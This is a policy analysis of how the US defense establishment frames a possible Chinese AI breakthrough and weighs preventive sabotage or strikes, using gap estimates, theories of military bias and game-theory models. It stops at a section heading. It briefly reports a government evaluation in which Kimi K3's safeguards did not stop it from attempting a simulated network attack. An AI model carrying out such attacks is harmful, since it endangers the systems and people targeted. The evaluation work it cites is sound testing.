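# How the US defense establishment describes a Chinese AI breakthrough, and whether that favors preventive action

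## The defense establishment, the feared breakthrough and the possible responses

Since 2014 the US Department of Defense has described artificial intelligence (AI) as a field in which the United States and China compete for military advantage. Officials, officers and defense analysts have often asked since then what would follow if China took the lead. Some expect a first-mover advantage, meaning a large and lasting gain for the state that makes a breakthrough first. A government that believed this might use sabotage or force to stop China from taking the lead. Others expect slower and smaller effects, which Washington could meet with competition, better defenses or talks. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so it matters a great deal which view a president would hear if American intelligence reported that China was about to pull ahead.

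### Who advises and who decides

The defense establishment consists of the Pentagon's civilian leaders, the armed services and their chiefs, the defense committees of Congress, and the think tanks that work for or advise them. Congress also has specialist advisers, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which it set up in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Some recent documents call the Defense Department the Department of War, a second name President Trump gave it in September 2025.

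The Pentagon pays for a good part of the think-tank work. RAND began just after the Second World War as an Army Air Forces project, and it still runs research centers sponsored by the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has a wider range of funders, including foundations, government agencies and companies, some of them arms makers. Philanthropies worried about AI catastrophes have also funded some of the AI research. Several of these funders benefit when the Chinese threat looks large, but their money does not determine what any one analyst concludes. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on China, lists both a call to constrain China's chip production and a call for Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI.

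None of these people can take the country to war. The president commands the armed forces and gives orders through the secretary of defense to the commanders in the field. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, is by law the president's principal military adviser and commands no troops. Only Congress can declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered strikes without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours and, in general, to stop after 60 days unless Congress agrees. Several presidents have disputed that it binds them. The president authorizes covert sabotage by an intelligence agency by signing a written finding, which the congressional intelligence committees see in secret. The defense establishment therefore influences these decisions mostly through its estimate of what China has,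 the options it gives the president, and how it words both.

### Three things that people call a breakthrough

Most headlines about a Chinese AI breakthrough concern a commercial product. In early 2025, the little-known company DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, as Gul recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. K3 beat the best public models of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible part of websites, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

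A new military or cyber capability is different, and K3 shows how large the difference can be. A week after the model's release, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested how well K3 could break into computers. In one test, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten tries, on a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

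A commercial advance can still become a military one, because armies can use commercial models. According to a CNAS (2026) paper on how Chinese firms copy American systems, China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernization and mass surveillance.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The U.S.-China commission uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission, that the Chinese term usually translated as "AGI" refers to broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence, and that Beijing ties it to goals such as factory productivity. An American who reads a translated Chinese plan for "AGI" may therefore mistake an industrial policy for an attempt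 to build a superhuman machine.

The breakthrough the defense establishment fears is a sudden advance that puts China level with or ahead of the United States in some militarily important capability, up to and including AGI. A better Chinese chatbot counts only to the extent that it brings China closer to that position.

### How far behind China stood in late 2026

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) measured a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. In June David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, spoke of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with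 U.S. safety debate*.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI diverged after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, cut its estimate to perhaps three to five months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, kept his at six to eight months in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported his view as a gap of a couple of weeks. By late November, the worry had shifted from the US to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

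Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 ran K3 through two popular indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on one that leans toward everyday coding and office tasks, and four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each test is. Percentages can also mislead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, but a few percent means little on tests that every top model nearly aces. For example, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, scored 98.6 on school competition mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5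 scored 78.

The gap can also be measured backward or forward in time. The usual measure is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward measure is how long China will need to match today's best American model, which is longer and less certain. For K3's maker, scaling01 projected that this would take about eight and a half months from the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. A planner who wants to know how much time is left needs the forward estimate, though newspapers mostly report the backward one.

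All these figures also leave out unreleased models. In scaling01's view, American labs were probably holding back their strongest systems, which would make the true American lead bigger. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good private models too. Outsiders cannot check either guess, but Stamos's is more troubling for someone who fears a surprise.

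The last difficulty is that part of China's capability comes from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China does with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The White House says that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and distillation to build K3. If so, staying six months behind is much easier for China than getting ahead, because once it leads, it has nobody ahead to copy. The gap in computing power also suggests that getting ahead would be hard. By Luong's figures for 2025, the largest American training run used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. But Luong also credits Chinese labs with advances in model design that American labs now use, so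 copying explains only part of China's capability.

In the same week, one adviser could therefore tell a president that China was a few weeks behind and another that it was most of a year behind, and each could cite a real measurement.

### What Washington could do

The possible responses run from building things at home to bombing things abroad.

- Racing faster means getting better American AI sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centers in the United States.
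- Resilience means being able to absorb whatever a Chinese capability could do. The government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used new AI abilities, as CNAS analysts point out, and building one would be a start.
- Deterrence means keeping China from acting by making it expect failure or unacceptable retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal from 2025, would have states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
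- Negotiation means seeking limits that both sides accept. The same IFP report that wants more data centers also wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.
- Chip denial means keeping the necessary hardware from Chinese developers. McGuire would cut them off from American computing power.
- Espionage means finding out what China has. The National Security Agency broke into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, as documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed in 2014.
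- Cyber sabotage means damaging a program through its computers. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.
- A military strike means destroying the program's buildings, machines or people. American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Chip denial, sabotage and strikes are coercive options because they harm the rival or deny it resources. Espionage alone leaves the rival's program running, but a spy who can copy files from a network can often delete them too, and the victim may not be able to tell which the spy intends to do.

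A cyberattack or a bombing can be either preemptive or preventive. A preemptive attack hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. Israel defended its strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 as preemptive because Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons at the time. Most lawyers who accept striking first accept it only against an imminent attack. Officials use the terms more loosely. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration used the term preemption while arguing for action against threats that were not yet imminent.

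Destroying a Chinese data center because the model being trained there might give China a lead would be preventive. That is harder to justify than a preemptive attack, such as knocking out a Chinese cyber unit hours before it attacked the American power grid. The preventive attack looks worthwhile only to someone who believes that China is close to a breakthrough, that its lead would be decisive, that it would use the lead against the United States, that an attack would work without intolerable consequences, and that no milder response would be enough.

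### Framings, and why they are not plans

A framing is a description of an event that picks out certain facts and makes a particular response seem natural. Kimi K3 was framed in several ways within weeks. "China just erased America's AI lead" presents AI as a race in which the two countries are now level, and the natural response is to speed up. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such copying "IP theft". Describing it as theft makes penalties seem natural, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the accusation could become the basis for action against Chinese AI companies.

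Other descriptions of Chinese AI support responses other than a strike. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with Chinese labs, frames the issue around political regimes, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Daniel Remler of CNAS wants policymakers to drop the "relative framing of an 'AI race'" and measure how dangerous Chinese systems are in absolute terms, whoever is ahead. That makes testing and restricting Chinese models the obvious next step. Luong describes a Chinese theory of leadership in which wide adoption matters more than any single breakthrough model. If the contest works that way, China's loss of any one laboratory or data center would not settle it, so a strike would have no decisive target.

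A framing makes some actions easier to think of and to defend afterwards, but it does not prove that anyone intends them. Services describe threats when they want money, officials talk tough to deter opponents or reassure allies, and think tanks want readers. The Trump administration's actions have not always matched its words. In the year it accused Moonshot of theft, it also carried out a pledge to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China, and by September it was expecting Xi in Washington, as Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. Mild language does not prove restraint either, because a government planning an attack has good reason to keep quiet about it.

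### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, including formal models of bargaining and war, can show which beliefs would make a preventive attack look worthwhile. Official documents are better evidence of whether anyone in Washington holds those beliefs. Many offices have to agree on a strategy before the secretary signs it, so its wording shows what the institution as a whole will accept. But that bargaining also removes much of what is contentious, and secrecy removes more, so the absence of a sabotage plan from a public strategy is weak evidence that none exists.

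Officers' speeches and testimony show what the people who would advise the president in a crisis say in public, usually while they are asking Congress for money. Think-tank reports show which arguments and ready-made options are available to a hurried official, but not which of them officials believe. Tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials and decide how to respond to an invented crisis, come closer to showing how people make decisions. But the players lose nothing if they choose badly, and the organizers decide in advance what information they will have.

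Presidents' past actions are the only evidence of what they did when the consequences were real. The cases are few, and most concern nuclear weapons. A decision to bomb a state that cannot strike American cities is a poor guide to what a president would do about China, which can strike them.

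## What theory and formal models predict

Since the 1980s, several political scientists have argued that military organizations tend to favor offense and early strikes, whoever the enemy is. If they are right, some of the advice a president receives about Chinese AI could favor them too, before anyone looks at the intelligence.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared the French, British and German armed forces between the world wars. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera each wrote a 1984 article on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that European general staffs shared before the First World War. Scott Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) used organization theory, the study of how large organizations follow their own interests and routines, to examine whether new nuclear powers would behave as cautiously as deterrence theorists expected. None of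 these works is about AI, and much of their evidence concerns European armies before 1940.

### Why officers might favor striking first

Military officers plan for the worst case because overrating an enemy wastes money, while underrating one may lose a war. Staffs therefore plan against what the enemy could do and give less weight to what it seems to want. Sagan adds that people who expect wars are more likely to become officers, and that their training then strengthens the expectation. A worst-case estimate does no harm as long as everyone remembers that it is one. People could easily forget this with Kimi K3, whose simulated attack on a company network succeeded only once in ten tries. A briefer who mentioned only that success would be presenting a possible outcome as the expected one.

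Posen puts more weight on the wish to control events. War is confusing, but an attacker can at least choose the time and place, follow a plan its troops have rehearsed and make the enemy improvise, while a defender has to wait. Posen infers that officers will also be uncomfortable with deterrence by threat of punishment, because it works only by changing a foreign leader's mind, and a staff can't calculate that the way it can count the aircraft it expects to destroy. Snyder noticed that German planners before 1914 talked themselves into believing they could beat France in about six weeks because they had decided they had to, before Russia could bring its full army to bear. The French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne in September 1914.

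"Better now than later" is the reasoning closest to prevention itself. Van Evera describes governments that watched a rival grow and saw their window for winning a war close. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, reportedly told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. That argument holds up only if a war is coming anyway, since otherwise the attacker starts the war it feared. Sagan thinks officers are especially prone to this reasoning because they more often regard an eventual war as inevitable. Van Evera adds that the window also depends on how easy people think it is to attack. Where defenders have the advantage, a neighbor's growth is less alarming because even a stronger neighbor would struggle to conquer anyone.

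An unbiased civilian could reason the same way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war is destructive, two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a rising state cannot bind itself to keep a settlement, because it will be free to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Chinese and American promises not to exploit a lead in AI would both have this problem.

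Militaries may also favor offense because it brings them money and independence. Posen argues that offensive operations tend to need larger and more complicated forces, and that civilians find them harder to second-guess. According to Snyder, the French General Staff clung to all-out attack before 1914 partly because that doctrine supported its case for a long-serving professional army, against republican reformers who wanted to rely on reservists. The budget motive favors attack less clearly in the case of AI, because a service can use a feared Chinese breakthrough to ask for its own AI systems, more computing power or better network defenses, any of which probably costs more than one sabotage operation. The motive therefore gives a service a reason to exaggerate the danger, but not much reason to recommend a strike.

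Sagan also expects officers to give little weight to diplomacy, because they spend their careers on military means and leave politics to others. Their plans often cover only the operation itself. The options they bring to a president may therefore leave out talks and ignore the years after a strike, when the rival rebuilds and looks for revenge.

Not all of the history fits these theories that militaries prefer offense. The French army of the 1930s prepared for a defensive war behind the Maginot Line. Posen argues that it did so because France was weaker than Germany and wanted its allies to share the burden of fighting. Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997), instead blames the army's conviction that conscripts who served only one year could not manage anything more ambitious. Britain's Royal Air Force did prefer bombers, but in the late 1930s civilian ministers who feared Germany made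 it put more into fighters and air defense. Posen concludes that civilians intervene when a threat looks serious. If so, a military bias toward attack does most harm when civilians are inattentive or share it.

The main reply to all of these theories is that officers often know the costs of war best. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers are pessimists who want strong forces but rarely want to use them. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American generals were no keener than civilian advisers to intervene, but were keener to use a lot of force after intervening. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that the United States started fewer military disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans. Todd Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*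 (2004) points the other way, linking weak civilian control to starting more disputes. Both could be right, because generals who answer to civilians may be more cautious than generals who run the country. For the United States, which has firm civilian control, the reply seems to deserve at least as much weight as Sagan's worry. It applies less well to cyber sabotage, which puts few American lives at risk and so removes one of a soldier's best reasons for caution.

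### The five beliefs and a simple test

These habits can affect a decision only by changing what decision-makers believe. The case for a preventive attack rests on five beliefs: that the rival is close to a breakthrough, that its lead would be decisive, that it would use the lead against the United States, that an attack would work with tolerable consequences, and that no milder measure would suffice.

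A little arithmetic shows how the beliefs combine. Let p be the chance that the rival succeeds soon, and d the chance that its success is decisive and that it uses it against the United States. L is the loss if that happens. If Washington waits, its expected loss is p × d × L. If it attacks, it removes a share s of that danger and pays C, the cost of attacking, with any retaliation included. Its expected loss is then p × d × (1 − s) × L + C. Attacking beats waiting only if

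p × d × s × L > C

Suppose that L is 100 and C is 30. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Situation | p | d | s | p × d × s × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed on every count | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 48.6 | Attack |
| A lead would probably not be decisive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 16.2 | Wait |
| An attack would remove little of the danger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.2 | Wait |
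| Resilience makes a lead less dangerous | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27 | Wait |

China is as close to a breakthrough in the last three rows as in the first. Being sure that a rival is about to succeed is therefore a poor argument for attacking it, unless there is also good reason to think that the success would be decisive and that an attack would stop it.

Because the estimates are multiplied, small errors in the same direction compound into a large one. If the right values are 0.6 for p, 0.6 for d and 0.5 for s, the result is 18 and Washington should wait. An analyst who sets each value 0.2 too high gets 44.8 and recommends an attack, though none of the three estimates looks unreasonable. The organizational theories give reasons to expect such errors. Worst-case thinking raises estimates of p and d, faith in offense raises estimates of s, and neglect of the aftermath lowers estimates of C.

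The harm from attacking, C, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Since p, d and s cannot exceed 1, the left side of the inequality cannot exceed L. If attacking would do as much harm as the loss it is meant to prevent, no estimate of Chinese progress can justify it. One can read a C of 30 as a 30 percent chance that the attack starts a war as bad as the loss, ignoring any other harm. For someone who puts that chance at 50 percent, C is 50, and an attack is not justified even in the table's most alarming case, where the left side is 48.6.

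The inequality compares an attack only with doing nothing, so it can't show whether a milder measure would be better. Suppose chip controls would remove 30 percent of the danger at a cost of 5. In the most alarming case, where the danger is 81, the controls would bring a net gain of 19.3, compared with 18.6 for the attack. The attack passes the test even though the controls are the better choice, and a paper that compares a strike only with inaction would miss this.

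Resilience instead makes a Chinese success less harmful. Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to toughen its AI infrastructure and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and they explicitly do not present this as a way to win the race. With the table's numbers, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 makes waiting the better choice, even if nobody slows China down.

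### How decisive a lead would be

Scholars disagree mostly about d. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that it is low. AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but it would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victory hard in wars between great powers. The paper concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers agree with this assessment.

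Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single advance would give a state a decisive lead. Each generation of AI may improve on the last without letting its owner dominate everyone who has the previous one. They add that current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, which makes any lead hard to keep. They mean this as a warning to Americans who want to race, but American spies could presumably steal models from China too if it were ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a similar point about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. Reaching ASI a week before the other side would not automatically bring supremacy, because that depends on the size of the gap.

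The case for a high d rests mainly on the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. If that happened, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability, and the other side might never catch up. Many analysts estimated in 2026 that China was six or eight months behind, and that gap would then matter far more than the same gap in ordinary software. Nobody can yet rule this out. But even a very capable AI would not change a military balance without factories, weapons and commanders who trust it, all of which would take time.

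Leaders act on their own estimate of d, which may be well above the true value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a decisive lead is likely, but they expect states in a race to consider sabotage and even missile strikes out of fear of being left behind.

Putting a number on a guess can also make it seem better founded than it is. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) objects to the percentages that AI executives attach to human extinction, because there are no past cases to base the odds on. He accepts such figures as long as everyone understands that they express someone's confidence. The same caution applies to p and d. An intelligence agency can estimate p, with difficulty, from chips and test results, but it has almost nothing on which to base an estimate of d.

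### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

The most complete study of whether states would fight over AGI is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash set aside the technical question of whether AGI is coming and examine how its arrival would affect international stability. They published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

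Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables. The first is the expected shift in power, including its size, speed and duration. The second and third are how well the available preventive measures would work and how much they would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes both war and the extortionate demands a stronger rival might make without going to war. The simple test uses much the same variables. The shift in power and the expected conflict together make up most of d, effectiveness is s, and cost is C.

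They find that pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect change to be quick and the first mover's advantage to last. Conversely, Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, the state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to panic.

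Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The simple test may explain why. A state without AGI has to risk a war over a capability that nobody has seen, while a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, so it no longer has to guess at d, and it may have new tools that raise s or lower C.

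Burdette and Demelash's reasoning suggests that China may be in more danger of an American attack when the United States is ahead. If China got close to AGI before anyone had it, an American attack would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, which they consider less likely than an attack to protect one. If an American company already had AGI and a Chinese company was a few months from matching it, Washington would have a monopoly to protect and, by their reasoning, would be more tempted to attack, even though China would only be drawing level.

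*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a later paper (2026), largely supports the low estimate. It gives three reasons for doubting that leaders would go to war over AI. They may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They may be unable to eliminate the rival's program. And it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless from outside, such as a building full of computers. According to the paper, however, leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see that a rival's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

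*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that estimates of the danger vary dramatically from author to author. It suggests that the United States could try to show other governments that it would not use a lead in AI against them. The United States might not have to convince them completely, because a modest gain in their confidence could be enough to keep them from attacking. The same would hold if China led and tried to reassure Washington, though Fearon's commitment problem applies to both countries.

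Burdette and Demelash recommend making preventive attack harder by spreading out data centers, hardening them and building spares, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In the simple test, this lowers s. If China took the advice, an American strike would achieve less, and Washington would have less reason to order one. Washington would also lose an option that some Americans may want to keep.

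Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that if the risk of attack rises with leaders' belief in powerful AI, people who work on AI policy could make war more likely by explaining powerful AI to leaders. Clark accepts that keeping leaders ignorant sounds crazy, but thinks the objection to informing them has some force. The objection is weaker if the briefing is honest, because telling a president that AGI may be near raises p, but an honest briefing would also cover how slowly armies absorb new tools and how little a strike might achieve.

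### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the contest as a game between two identical countries. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff B.

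If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also causes harm c to both, where c stands for accidents, misuse, loss of control or a crisis between great powers.

The outcome depends on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while the other stays careful. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. The formulas come from RAND, but these numbers are only illustrative.

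| Choices | Payoff | With c = 10 | With c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5A + 0.5B for each | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c for each | 50 | 30 |
| Accelerating against a careful rival | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 |
| Staying careful against an accelerating rival | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does. A country that accelerates gets 74 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 26 if its rival also accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950.

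When c is 30, a country does best by copying the other. If its rival is careful, it gets 60 by staying careful and 54 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, it gets 6 by staying careful and 30 by accelerating. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither country wants to race, but each will if it expects the other to. Verification can help a great deal, because a country that can see its rival being careful has no reason to speed up.

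Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. In the simplest version, where each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, caution is stable only if it earns enough more than acceleration in the meantime to outweigh the temptation to accelerate and win the prize. With c at 10, that temptation is 14, the difference between 74 and 60. Caution then needs to earn only about 1.6 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in a given round, but 14 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems more imminent.

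The countries can also threaten each other with what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is far enough away, the threat works as long as mutual caution benefits each country more in the meantime than mutual acceleration would. But each country must be able to detect cheating to know when to carry out the threat.

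In the game, a country can speed up or stay careful, but it cannot attack the other or sabotage its laboratories, so the model cannot predict preventive action. It does bear on one belief that leads to such action, that a rival's victory would be intolerable. The countries race if A is far larger than B, and the same gap would make losing look intolerable. Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications. Real countries may disagree about the risks, they may gain different amounts from being first, and the one that comes second may profit from the first one's work. This last possibility fits China rather well, given how much Chinese developers have learned from American models.

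### Root's model, and why the models disagree

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, does include sabotage in its model. It starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country scores higher by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. But if each saboteur also loses 2 points through retaliation, sanctions or the discovery of its methods, sabotaging a cooperative rival brings 2 instead of 3, and sabotaging a saboteur brings 0 instead of 1. Both countries then do best by cooperating, though they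 are as selfish as before. They sabotaged each other in the first version because it assumed that sabotage did little harm to the saboteur and that nobody would be around later to punish it.

Root then adds further complications: a "wonder weapon" (RAND's term for a decisive military capability that AGI might suddenly make possible), repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation, in the form of joint efforts against proliferation, becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

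The two RAND models differ on the effect of repeated play. In Abraham and colleagues' model, many rounds can support cooperation, because a country that cheats loses the benefits of restraint in later rounds. In Root's model, repeated play makes the competition worse. These results are compatible because the promise of future cooperation restrains a country only if it expects the game to continue on similar terms. If one round might bring a weapon that ends the game, a country has more reason to hit the other side while it can.

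The importance of assumptions is plainest in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike becomes worthwhile when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, V is the prize, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is a fixed loss from acting. With π at 0.5 and I at 10, the prize has to reach 120 to justify a strike when D is 100, and 220 when D is 200. The attacker is therefore more reluctant to strike when it expects worse retaliation. In the paper's AGI race, D drops out of the calculation because waiting does not make disaster any less likely, so a country has no reason to wait however bad the expected disaster is.

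This bleak result depends on the paper's assumptions that whoever first attains AGI dominates the other side in every domain, and that the loser has no credible way to strike back. But China would still have nuclear weapons on the day an American laboratory reached AGI, and the United States would still have them if a Chinese laboratory got there first. For the second assumption to hold, AGI would have to disarm a nuclear power almost immediately. Moreover, the paper models the deployment of a risky AGI ahead of a rival, which is different from bombing the rival's data centers.

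Other scholars start from the same fears but recommend restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that racing would then be self-defeating. A rival that shared this belief might attack the leading program with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited, and the speed needed to stay ahead would make the winner more likely to lose control of its superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint as long as it can trust the other to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

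Game theory can support racing, mutual sabotage or restraint, depending on how much the winner gains, how dangerous it is to rush, and whether anyone can detect and punish cheating. An official who cites a model in favor of sabotage should have to defend its assumptions about those conditions.

### Telling a biased description from an accurate warning

An alarming description of Chinese AI may be accurate even if its author stands to gain from the alarm. The description's evidence for each of the five beliefs, and its treatment of the evidence against them, are a better guide to its accuracy than the author's motives.

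Suppose an intelligence report warns that a Chinese laboratory will soon have a model able to shut down the American power grid. Test results and chip counts would support the claim that the model is close. They would not show that the capability is decisive, which depends on whether the attack would work against defended networks and how long the power would stay off. The claim that Beijing would use it needs evidence about Chinese intentions, including reasons Beijing might hold back, such as fear of American retaliation. If the report recommends sabotage, it should also estimate how soon the laboratory could recover from backups and whether fixing the grid's software would achieve more.

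The IAPS paper is a good example of this approach. It breaks an argument about sabotage into separate premises, beginning with the claim that China expects superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and gives reasons for and against. The paper is about Chinese sabotage of American projects, but the method works just as well for American sabotage of Chinese ones. A biased account tends to document one belief at length, usually that China is close to a breakthrough, and assume the others. Reassuring accounts can do this too. For example, they may show that armies adopt technology slowly, then assume that an AI-enabled cyberattack would be equally slow.

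A speech or a few lines of testimony can hardly cover all five beliefs, so omitting one is weak evidence of bias. If the defense establishment has spent years documenting China's progress but has seldom asked whether a lead would be decisive or an attack would work, that is much stronger evidence.

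## Pentagon strategy documents from 2014 to 2024

Between 2014 and 2024, the Pentagon, the White House and a congressional commission published several strategies that dealt with AI and China. None of them makes the full case for a preventive attack. They discuss at length how fast China is catching up and what it wants, but give less space to whether a lead in AI would be decisive and almost none to whether an attack on a Chinese program would work.

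### The Third Offset

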